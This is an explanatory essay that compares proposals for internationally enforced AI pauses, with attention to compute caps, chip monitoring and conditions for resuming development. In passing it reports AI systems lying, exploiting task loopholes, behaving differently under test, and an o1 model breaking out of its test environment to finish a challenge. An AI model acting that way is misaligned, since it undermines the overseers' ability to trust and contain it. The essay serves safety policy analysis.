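# Internationally enforced pauses and halts as a path to safe superintelligence

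## What would count as a pause succeeding?

An internationally enforced pause is an agreement between governments, enforced by inspections and penalties, to stop some kinds of AI development for a time so that researchers can work out how to build far more powerful systems safely. Campaign groups, research institutes and forecasters have proposed several versions since 2023. These differ in what they would stop and for how long, but most of the people proposing them want the stop to end eventually and expect somebody to build superintelligence afterwards. Some prefer the term "halt" for a pause with no end date that lasts until the world meets stated conditions.

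Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. This closely follows the definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that at least matches humans on all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

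Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an aligned system more loosely, as one that tends to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that whose intentions these are depends on the context. The difference matters for judging a pause because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one small group would be aligned under the first definition, but most people outside the group might still call the result a disaster.

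### Why alignment might take longer

Some researchers expect superintelligence to arrive before anyone knows how to align it. They point out that developers don't write the rules a model follows. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, and no one can reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one in by hand. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at easier problems of the same kind. Users can still word a request so that a model gives an answer its developers tried to block, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes test results less reliable. If AI takes over AI research, capability might go from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or a few years, and the hardest alignment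 problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

Scher and colleagues offer this as their view and do not try to defend it fully. Expert opinion varies widely. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Some of those who do worry think the gap could narrow. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), puts much of his hope in AIs that do alignment research, since human researchers are too few and too slow. He argues that the amount of time those AIs have would still matter.

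### What a pause can act on

Bengio and colleagues attribute progress at the frontier to computing power, algorithms and data. Most discussions of a pause fold these into two inputs, training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For leading language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The name is a little misleading because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, better training data may account for most of it.

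The two multiply, and researchers call the product effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better methods

A pause can restrict compute or research, but whichever it leaves unrestricted will continue to raise capability. If governments cap the size of training runs but allow research to continue, developers will need less and less compute to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues assume that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. After five years under a fixed cap, a developer could then train a model that would have taken 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute at the start. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit what once took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. If governments instead freeze methods but leave chips unrestricted, training compute would rise by a factor of about 3,000 over the same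 five years at its current fivefold yearly growth.

How fast the methods improve is very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, give a factor of two to six a year. The Epoch AI newsletter gives a guess of ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. Over five years, a yearly factor of two compounds to 32 and a factor of ten to 100,000, so the same cap could be fairly tight or nearly useless. However, some of the measured gains may come from a handful of methods that help more at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind most current models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for frontier models, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments used far less compute than any frontier model, so it would be risky to base a treaty on them.

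### Wei Dai's five success stories

Stopping either input is only a means, and the purpose of a pause depends on a success story, which is a full account of how the world gets from today to a good outcome with advanced AI. Wei Dai's *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019) did much to popularize the term. Dai had noticed that safety researchers use similar phrases to describe different goals. Dai thought that asking each researcher for the scenario in which their work helps bring about a good outcome would show what they were aiming at and make their aims easier to compare.

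The post describes five such scenarios. In the Sovereign Singleton, an autonomous superhuman AI takes over the world and optimizes it according to some specification of human values. In the Pivotal Tool, people use a powerful AI for one decisive but limited act, after which it stops and waits for instructions. In the Corrigible Contender, a semi-autonomous AI acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes successfully with rival AIs for resources and influence. In the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, world powers limit the development or deployment of AI to give safety researchers more time, while people use safer, weaker AIs to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems. In the Research Assistant, a project with a small lead widens it by building AIs that help with its research.

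Dai then rated all five on seven points:

| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety problems | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead needed over competitors | High | High | None | None | Low |
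| Can give up capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The term "human safety" puzzled some of the post's readers. It refers roughly to how much depends on the people in charge having sound judgment and decent motives.

The Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is effectively a pause. Its appeal is that the AI has little autonomy, poses easy safety problems, needs no lead over competitors, and can be less capable than it might have been. But this is the only one of the five stories that assumes strong global coordination to keep unaligned competitors from arising. Dai concluded that it looks very attractive, "if only strong global coordination could be achieved".

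One reader would have rated the AI's autonomy as medium instead. Rohin Shah, the researcher whom Dai credits with the idea, replied that the need for coordination was less fixed, since the world might get by with less of it if the limited AIs turned out to be competitive anyway.

The "low" rating for safety problems is a bigger difficulty. It makes sense for the limited AIs that people would use in the meantime, but not for the "very safe and highly capable AGI" that the researchers are supposed to be designing while the limit is in place. That AGI's safety problems are presumably as hard as those in the other columns, but the story postpones them and leaves them out of the rating.

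Dai also does not describe how the world powers would enforce their limit, what the researchers would have to achieve, or how the limit would end. These omissions are not a serious fault in a short post meant to classify research aims. Dai noted a similar gap in a related scenario, the Pivotal Tool, writing that fully solving alignment would probably take several more years or decades after the decisive act, and that it was unclear how to create a safe environment for that work. Anyone who proposes a pause should also explain how to create that environment.

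### The five steps of a full story

With those gaps filled in, a pause that leads to safe superintelligence has five steps:

1. It begins. Enough governments agree to stop, and they do so before anyone has built the systems they fear.
2. It holds. The members keep to the limits, inspectors catch those who cheat, and nobody outside the agreement builds superintelligence instead.
3. People use the time. Researchers find out how to align much more capable systems, and governments prepare for them.
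4. Someone judges, on evidence, that development can safely go on.
5. Development resumes in a way that keeps what the pause has gained.

A failure at any step can spoil the others. Scher and colleagues point out that if governments begin after a dangerous model exists, they must control the running of AI as well as its training, which takes far more invasive measures. If too few governments take part, a pause gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States, pausing alone, might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause may also hold for years and then collapse if leaders come to believe that a rival is hiding a project. Those leaders could drop the agreement and build superintelligence themselves, whether or not the research is finished.

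The middle steps can fail even if everyone follows the rules. Carlsmith warns that the strictest proposals, which shut down nearly all AI development, may not leave room for the alignment research that the pause is supposed to allow time for. Step three therefore depends on what negotiators write into the agreement at step one. At step four, officials may accept a flawed solution and build a misaligned superintelligence with more confidence than they would have had before, or they may never be satisfied, and the pause becomes a permanent ban that nobody chose. A careless restart can also waste good work, for instance if unused chips and methods have piled up and allow a sudden jump in capabilities.

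If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all five go well is about 33%. At 90% per step, it is 59%. These numbers are only illustrative, and they treat success as all-or-nothing, whereas researchers keep what they have learned even if a pause breaks down at the second step. Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. This seems right, provided that people start the work early and publish it where the next developers can use it.

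### Delay and success

A pause succeeds to the extent that people use the time to make superintelligence less likely to end in catastrophe. Let r(0) be the probability of catastrophe if development carries on today, and r(T) the probability if the world first pauses for T years. The second probability has to account for every way the pause might end, including a collapse of the agreement or a secret project that gets there first. If people's work during the pause makes r(T) clearly lower than r(0), the pause has succeeded by that amount. If the two are equal, it has only delayed the risk, even if it lasted for decades.

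In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) expects a deal between the United States and China to fall apart if the two countries do nothing with it for fifty years, leaving us "right back where we started". The deal is the basis of "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario to which Alexander contributed some of the writing.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a related result with a model that counts only the interests of people alive today. The model assumes that people keep dying at the ordinary rate, about 170,000 a day worldwide, until superintelligence arrives, and that a successful launch lowers the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The chance that the launch kills everyone declines as safety work advances. In this model, the optimal wait is longest when safety progress is moderately slow. When progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it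 is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching sooner is better. The exception is when the initial risk is very high and there is almost no safety progress, in which case it is best never to launch. Because Bostrom sets the rate of safety progress as an input, the model can't show whether a real pause would speed that progress up or slow it down, which is the subject of much of the disagreement about pauses.

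Even if catastrophe is coming anyway, delay is worth a great deal if it gives eight billion people twenty more years of ordinary life. Someone who thinks alignment is close to hopeless could reasonably support a pause for that reason alone. But delay is a different goal from safe superintelligence, and it calls for an agreement designed to last as long as possible, with no planned end.

r(T) can also turn out higher than r(0). Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and Carlsmith, who favours restraint, lists several ways this might happen. Careful countries could give up ground to authoritarian ones. Enforcement could concentrate power over AI in very few hands. A clumsy early attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer, and governments might then find it harder to try again when the evidence of danger was stronger.

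## What did the first pause plans propose?

The call for a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, had signed it when Fortune (2023) reported on it a week later, and the total has since passed 31,000. Three longer plans followed over the next year and a half: a draft treaty, a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI, and a roadmap from the nonprofit ControlAI.

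### The six-month letter

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They did not ask for a stop to AI research in general, and *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that existing products could stay on the market.

During the six months, the labs and independent experts would mainly write a common set of safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the protocols. Developers would also help policymakers to set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. The letter therefore addresses the third and fourth steps of a success story by naming the work to be done and a standard for judging it. But the standard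 is poorly supported, because the precedent cited in a footnote is a far lower bar, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Most people would agree that a new car poses no unreasonable risk, but few would call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

Six months was also very little time to write the protocols. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which only summarizes the evidence on AI risks, came out in January 2025, 22 months after the letter. The letter also has no rule for what the labs should do if the six months end before the protocols are finished.

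No leading lab paused. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report, and the leading developers have since trained models far more capable than GPT-4. Governments did respond to the wider concern, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A Biden executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU AI Act puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a special class for systemic risk. Britain, South Korea and France hosted summits, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. Some of these initiatives resemble what the signatories wanted from policymakers, but none required anyone to stop training, and Scholefield and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

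### Miotti and Wasil's treaty

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", under which governments would cap the compute used to train civilian and military AI systems, rather than rely on labs to limit it voluntarily. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could continue if they showed that they followed rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system. It would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

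These thresholds are low. Scholefield and colleagues found that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislators do, and 10²¹ FLOP is the lowest on their list. PauseAI's later proposal puts GPT-4 at around 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is roughly right, the treaty's ban, which extends to possession and use, would have outlawed a product that millions of people were already using.

The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold and adjust it for algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the members would have to cut the threshold by two thirds each year to keep capability constant. After a little over six years it would reach 10²¹ FLOP, the level at which the treaty's regulation originally began. Each cut would ban some work that had been legal the year before, so the annual meetings would probably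 become harder over time.

Miotti and Wasil planned for emergencies in more detail than the letter did. Each member would write emergency plans and test them regularly, to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the limit, or withdraw access to a dangerous model. Leaders would have a hotline, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

The treaty is weaker on verification, or how members check each other's compliance. Members would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency, so there would be no inspectors when the treaty took effect. Only two ratifications would bring it into force, even if neither country had an AI industry to slow. A government that suspected a rival of cheating could also leave legally with six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threaten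 its supreme interests.

This was nevertheless the first of the four plans with an explicit exit clause. The agency may lift the moratorium if it acquires "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. Under the preamble, the necessary national and international governance must also be in place already. The agency would do its own research on how to control very powerful systems, so it would have produced much of the evidence it judged, and the treaty does not provide for an outside check. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil proposed that a "Multinational AGI Consortium" should be the only developer working above 10²⁴ FLOP. They also argued that developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety, instead of regulators having to prove danger.

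### PauseAI's indefinite pause

PauseAI (2024) dropped the time limit, which makes its proposal a halt. In the October 2024 version, the group wanted developers to stop training models that outperform GPT-4 "until we know how to build them safely" and can put them under democratic control.

Individual countries could start at once, especially the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. But PauseAI did not expect any country to hold back for long while others went ahead, so it wanted a summit to produce a treaty that every UN member state would sign. One government could block that treaty by refusing to sign, whereas Miotti and Wasil's treaty could start with two members.

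A system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters (also called weights), used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The third test is meant to catch efficient models that stay under the other two limits, but Scholefield and colleagues report that PauseAI concedes capabilities are hard to predict and the test may be hard to enforce. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would be exempt. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a certain size, for which PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example. That is smaller than the 2019 model GPT-2, so the agency would have to process many applications for harmless models.

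PauseAI lists chip tracking, energy monitoring, data centre inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, among other ways to enforce the pause. But a cap on compute can't solve the problem of falling training costs. PauseAI expects that one day somebody could train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and slowing the improvement of chips. These measures would be far more intrusive than a limit on a few giant training runs, and governments would have to enforce them against academics and hobbyists. Still, it is hard to see how an open-ended halt could last without such measures.

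The conditions for ending the pause are demanding and vague. Developers could train more powerful systems only if somebody could guarantee their safety, and even controllable AI would have to be under strong democratic control before anyone built it. Agency staff would test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, but PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. Scholefield and colleagues explain that small changes to a test's wording can significantly change the result, and that no one can foresee every capability that might do harm. PauseAI does not say what besides testing could provide the guarantee. For research, it proposes only that the agency hold regular meetings on the progress of AI safety. It accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case nobody should ever train such systems.

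Holly Elmore, who campaigns for the same kind of treaty, has described what might happen during the pause. She argues that academics can't keep up now, because the models in a paper are at least a year old by the time it passes peer review. If companies stopped training larger models, she says, independent researchers could study the existing ones properly and reach a scientific consensus. This is a plausible account of how the third step might lead to the fourth. However, if the hardest alignment problems appear only in more capable systems, the consensus might not apply to those systems. Elmore leaves open whether alignment is possible at all, and asks what principled basis there would be for choosing a permanent limit on AI if it isn't.

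Others worked on the practical side. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", and one of the authors is Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI. They want governments to be able to intervene at three points:

- in the hardware, for instance with chips that enforce a FLOP limit or run only under a licence
- in the supply chain, with a global register of chips and identity checks on buyers
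- in law, through export controls and production quotas

At each point, somebody has to set the rule, somebody has to enforce it, and somebody has to check afterwards that it worked. Income tax is similar, in that lawmakers write the tax code, employers withhold the money, and auditors look for fraud.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a method for keeping a compute cap up to date. Whenever a new model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before, regulators would lower the cap to match. This gives an expert panel something to measure, but it works only if developers disclose their efficient models.

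Hardware controls matter because a limit on the size of data centres delays training very little unless it is very tight. Regulatory proposals often mention a computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second and a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. At full speed, that cluster would reach the limit in 10²⁵ ÷ 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The cluster would have to be about 300 times smaller for the same run to take a year. The authors do not assume that the political will exists or that all the technology is ready. They focus on how to stop training and say much less about lifting the halt.

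### "A Narrow Path"

In 2024, Miotti published a much fuller plan, *A Narrow Path*, written with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, through ControlAI, which Miotti founded and directs. The four assumed that superintelligence threatens extinction and looked for a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave a stable world, without one country imposing the solution on the rest. Their plan has three phases, numbered from zero.

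#### Phase 0: Safety

Phase 0 aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would pass laws and set up institutions immediately, without waiting for a treaty. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called the number a "forcing function". A definite period lets planners check whether their measures together would prevent superintelligence for that long. Miotti also thought that new institutions and science might need most of that time, whereas superintelligence might otherwise arrive in three to fifteen years. The 20 years are therefore a planning figure, and the pause would not end just because they had passed.

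The first of Phase 0's four safety conditions is that AIs may not improve other AIs, since a system that can do so might soon become too capable for the other safeguards to control. The rule applies only to "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimization rather than write by hand, so it doesn't cover ordinary software. GPT-4 would not be allowed to help considerably in developing GPT-5, but an AI could transcribe the developers' meetings, and chip companies could keep using AI to design chips. Courts would decide the cases in between.

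One early reader of *A Narrow Path* doubted that this condition belonged in the plan, expecting it to be too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The authors pointed to their narrow definition, but another reader replied that it still seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That objection is strong. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that companies were already using their models to speed up their engineers. The practice has become far more common since, so the rule would now have to end an established habit that it might once have prevented.

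The second condition prohibits any AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example was a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. The testers gave the model a computer security challenge that was accidentally broken. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the challenge and solved it there. It stayed on the server but crossed a boundary that the testers had expected to hold.

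The third condition forbids "unbounded" AIs, meaning those whose developers cannot say in advance what the AI will and won't be able to do. An engineer can calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone builds it. The developers of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can be confident that it will not start hacking computers. Nobody can give a similar assurance about a large general model, whose users may still be discovering new abilities a year after its release. Miotti believes that developers could put bounds on general systems too, for example by showing that a model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked out the subject from other material. He concedes that predicting the bounds of a full superintelligence would be very hard.

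The fourth condition limits general intelligence. Developers would need licences, with thresholds set mainly by training compute, and governments would also cap the total computing power of each data centre. The data centre cap would give inspectors time to catch cheats, which nuclear negotiators call breakout time, because a cheat would have to smuggle in chips and then wait years for an illegal training run to finish. As a fail-safe, testers would compare AIs with human remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperformed the humans would count as over the compute threshold, however little compute its developers had used.

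The plan depends heavily on that fail-safe over 20 years, because the ban on AIs improving AIs leaves human researchers free to keep improving methods. If their work made training three times as efficient every year, the gain after 20 years would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. To offset that, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁵, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a few seconds. Progress would probably slow under a cap, but even a yearly doubling would multiply efficiency by a million over the same period. One reader called this the plan's primary weakness, since inspecting large data centres doesn't stop anyone from finding better algorithms. The remote-worker test would catch the resulting systems only after somebody had built them, and Miotti thinks the danger starts at roughly the level of ability it tests for.

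#### Phase 1: Stability

National laws could collapse if countries that obeyed them saw others racing ahead. Phase 1 aims for an international oversight system that can withstand geopolitical rivalry and rogue developers. Its first condition is non-proliferation, because an agreement is easier to keep when fewer countries and groups have the most dangerous systems. This would limit the free release of powerful models' weights. Miotti defends it partly on privacy grounds, arguing that once dangerous AI is in every home, only mass surveillance could control it.

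Phase 1 has two main institutions. The International AI Safety Commission would do for AI what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Its staff would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each country licenses its developers and enforces the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor one another, and members would sanction those who broke the rules. Miotti thinks inspectors could begin with existing methods, since large data centres are hard to hide, and later use chips that report whether a training run has a valid licence.

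The other institution, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), is the reward for joining. It would be a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Its researchers would work under the kind of security that protects state secrets, and could do more advanced work than any private company was allowed to do. Member countries would share the results once GUARD had proved them safe. The interviewer asked why a country such as Nigeria should expect to receive anything, given that most breakthroughs can also serve as weapons. Miotti replied that GUARD might release some results only to member governments, through special channels. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but it gives Nigeria little assurance, because whoever ran the channels could decide that almost anything was too dangerous to share. Control of the laboratory would matter even more once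 it could build something that gave its holder a decisive advantage.

#### Phase 2: Flourishing

Once rogue development is under control, Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* aims to build transformative AI that humans control, meaning AI that could automate a large part of human work but remains a tool. This would require scientific foundations that the field lacks, so the plan calls for a science of intelligence, a metrology (a science of measurement) to go with it, and engineering methods that make systems safe by design.

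Miotti compares AI today with the study of heat before thermometers. Developers know that more compute makes a better model, but they can't predict at what point it will be able to persuade people or write software as well as a professional. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Miotti proposed starting with direct comparisons, such as how much of a salesperson's job a given model can do, and building a general theory from the results. Scientists could then use the theory to calculate where superintelligence begins, subtract a safety margin and stop there. Engineers would also write formal specifications of what a system must never do and try to prove mathematically that it complies, as they already do for some military helicopter software. The first proofs could cover only the core parts of a system, under assumptions such as no internet access and a fixed amount of compute.

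The interviewer was sceptical, since engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a good theory of heat. Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory and said they are doing so now. But a factory's owners can learn from an explosion, whereas a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Before the first nuclear test, physicists could at least calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because they had a theory. Miotti also mentioned that some later nuclear explosions were much larger than their designers had predicted. That example both supports and weakens his case, since a safety margin protects people only if it is larger than the error in the theory.

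This plan covers the most ground of the four, but the order of its phases is a problem. In Phase 1, GUARD's researchers would work on systems too dangerous for private companies, before Phase 2 had supplied the science needed to prove those systems safe. Even if the phases overlapped and some partial proofs came early, capability would start rising again inside one laboratory while the pause was still nominally in force. The plan also doesn't lead to superintelligence. Miotti described the aim of Phase 2 as "not super intelligence, but transformative AI", so the plan stops short of the fifth step on purpose. Anyone who eventually wants safe superintelligence would have to add another phase.

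ControlAI's later work has moved further toward prohibition. Its 2025 Direct Institutional Plan turned the four conditions into a list of banned capabilities, with regulators who could revoke licences, delete systems and bring criminal charges. The plan redefined an unbounded AI as one without a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. A developer with a good safety case may therefore go ahead, but the ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks has no such exception. Miotti (2026) argued for an outright ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* also recommends prohibition as the first step, on the grounds that no one can control a superintelligence.

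### What would let anyone start again?

The four plans' standards for ending the pause range from "beyond a reasonable doubt" to "compelling evidence" to a guarantee. These standards describe how sure somebody must be, but none of the plans specifies which experiments or findings would justify that confidence.

The Future of Life Institute has since replaced its proposed six-month limit with conditions. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This at least identifies scientists and the public as the groups who must agree. But scientists now disagree widely about AI risk, and the statement does not specify what share of them would make a consensus or what evidence should persuade them.

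*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a rival proposal from 2024, does suggest a numerical limit. Developers could go on building more general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of a model was below, say, 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which the proposal gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. If a hundred such models were running and their risks were independent, the total would be about 0.2% a year, or roughly 18% over a century, so the limit would have to cover all models together. Measuring the risk is the larger difficulty. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI escaping human control. The proposal leaves that judgement to the AI safety institutes, but Scholefield and colleagues point out that the British institute has said its evaluations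 cannot certify a system as safe.

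## What must a halt stop, and how could it be checked?

The plans of 2023 and 2024 mostly left the details of inspection to later negotiators. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) filled in many of these details in a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with notes on their choices and on the arms control treaties they borrowed from. The agreement would stop both large training runs and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Most of the other articles are there because the United States and China would not trust each other's claims to have stopped.

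The drafters believed this would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. They warned that further AI progress could make it inadequate, and a year has passed since then.

### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It could admit others later and would act only by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would update the definitions, track chips and coordinate inspections. Either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

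MIRI's earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a council of fifteen that took most decisions by majority vote. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other members would elect countries to the remaining ten. A council of two can decide faster, and it reflects who leads in AI. But either member can block almost anything, including a change that both countries' scientists think is urgent.

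### The limits on training

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show officials their code and data in advance and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission. The Technical Body could also grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

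People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would have been unenforceable. Further training of an old model would have its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, reports that fine-tuning a model for a particular task typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The limit would therefore allow developers to adapt a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but not to rebuild it.

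These limits were well below the frontier even in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January of that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. The ban would have begun at a quarter of the first figure and a fifth of the second, at a cost of roughly a million dollars per run. Miotti and Wasil's treaty had the same upper limit, but more recent proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that only four specify a limit on training compute. Apart from MIRI's, these put the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 10 to 1,000 times higher. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 offers some precedent for a limit below what people have already built, since it forced the great powers to scrap dozens of warships.

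MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the number is so low. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Companies can predict how a larger model will score on a statistical measure of error, but it is hard to tell from that score what the model will be able to do, and the predictions assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but testers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate.

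*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One reason is that users can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem, which takes no training compute. MIRI accepts that compute is only a rough guide and describes its limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP won't be enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

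That risk grows with time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a fourfold reduction takes about 15 months, so by the spring of 2026 a developer could probably have matched DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the limit. To keep the limit as strict as it was in November 2025, negotiators at the end of 2026 would have to lower it to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Finding the chips and watching them

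A training limit is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The agreement measures computing hardware in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Any cluster of more than 16 would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded university laboratories but hardly any hobbyists.

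Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay on the register until officials had overseen its destruction. Private companies could keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

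The limit of 16 follows from a calculation about time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers now often use for training. If a training run uses half of that capacity, which is realistic but optimistic, the cluster's speed is:

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Dividing each threshold by this speed gives the time that the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach it:

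| Training compute | Rule in the agreement | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 625,000 seconds, or about a week |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of old models | About 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on new training | 62.5 million seconds, or about two years |

Somebody with unregistered chips could therefore reach the lowest threshold easily, but would have to run them for two years to train a prohibited model. MIRI points out that this would be longer than any training run so far and that somebody might notice. The example cluster in many regulatory proposals, which performs 10²⁰ operations a second, is about 6,000 times faster than those chips.

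Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones, and making sure that nobody misuses the chips in monitored facilities. They expect finding existing chips to fail first as limits are lowered, because small facilities give inspectors much less evidence than large ones. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of around 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. For the smallest clusters, the rule would therefore depend on owners obeying the law and on employees reporting those who didn't.

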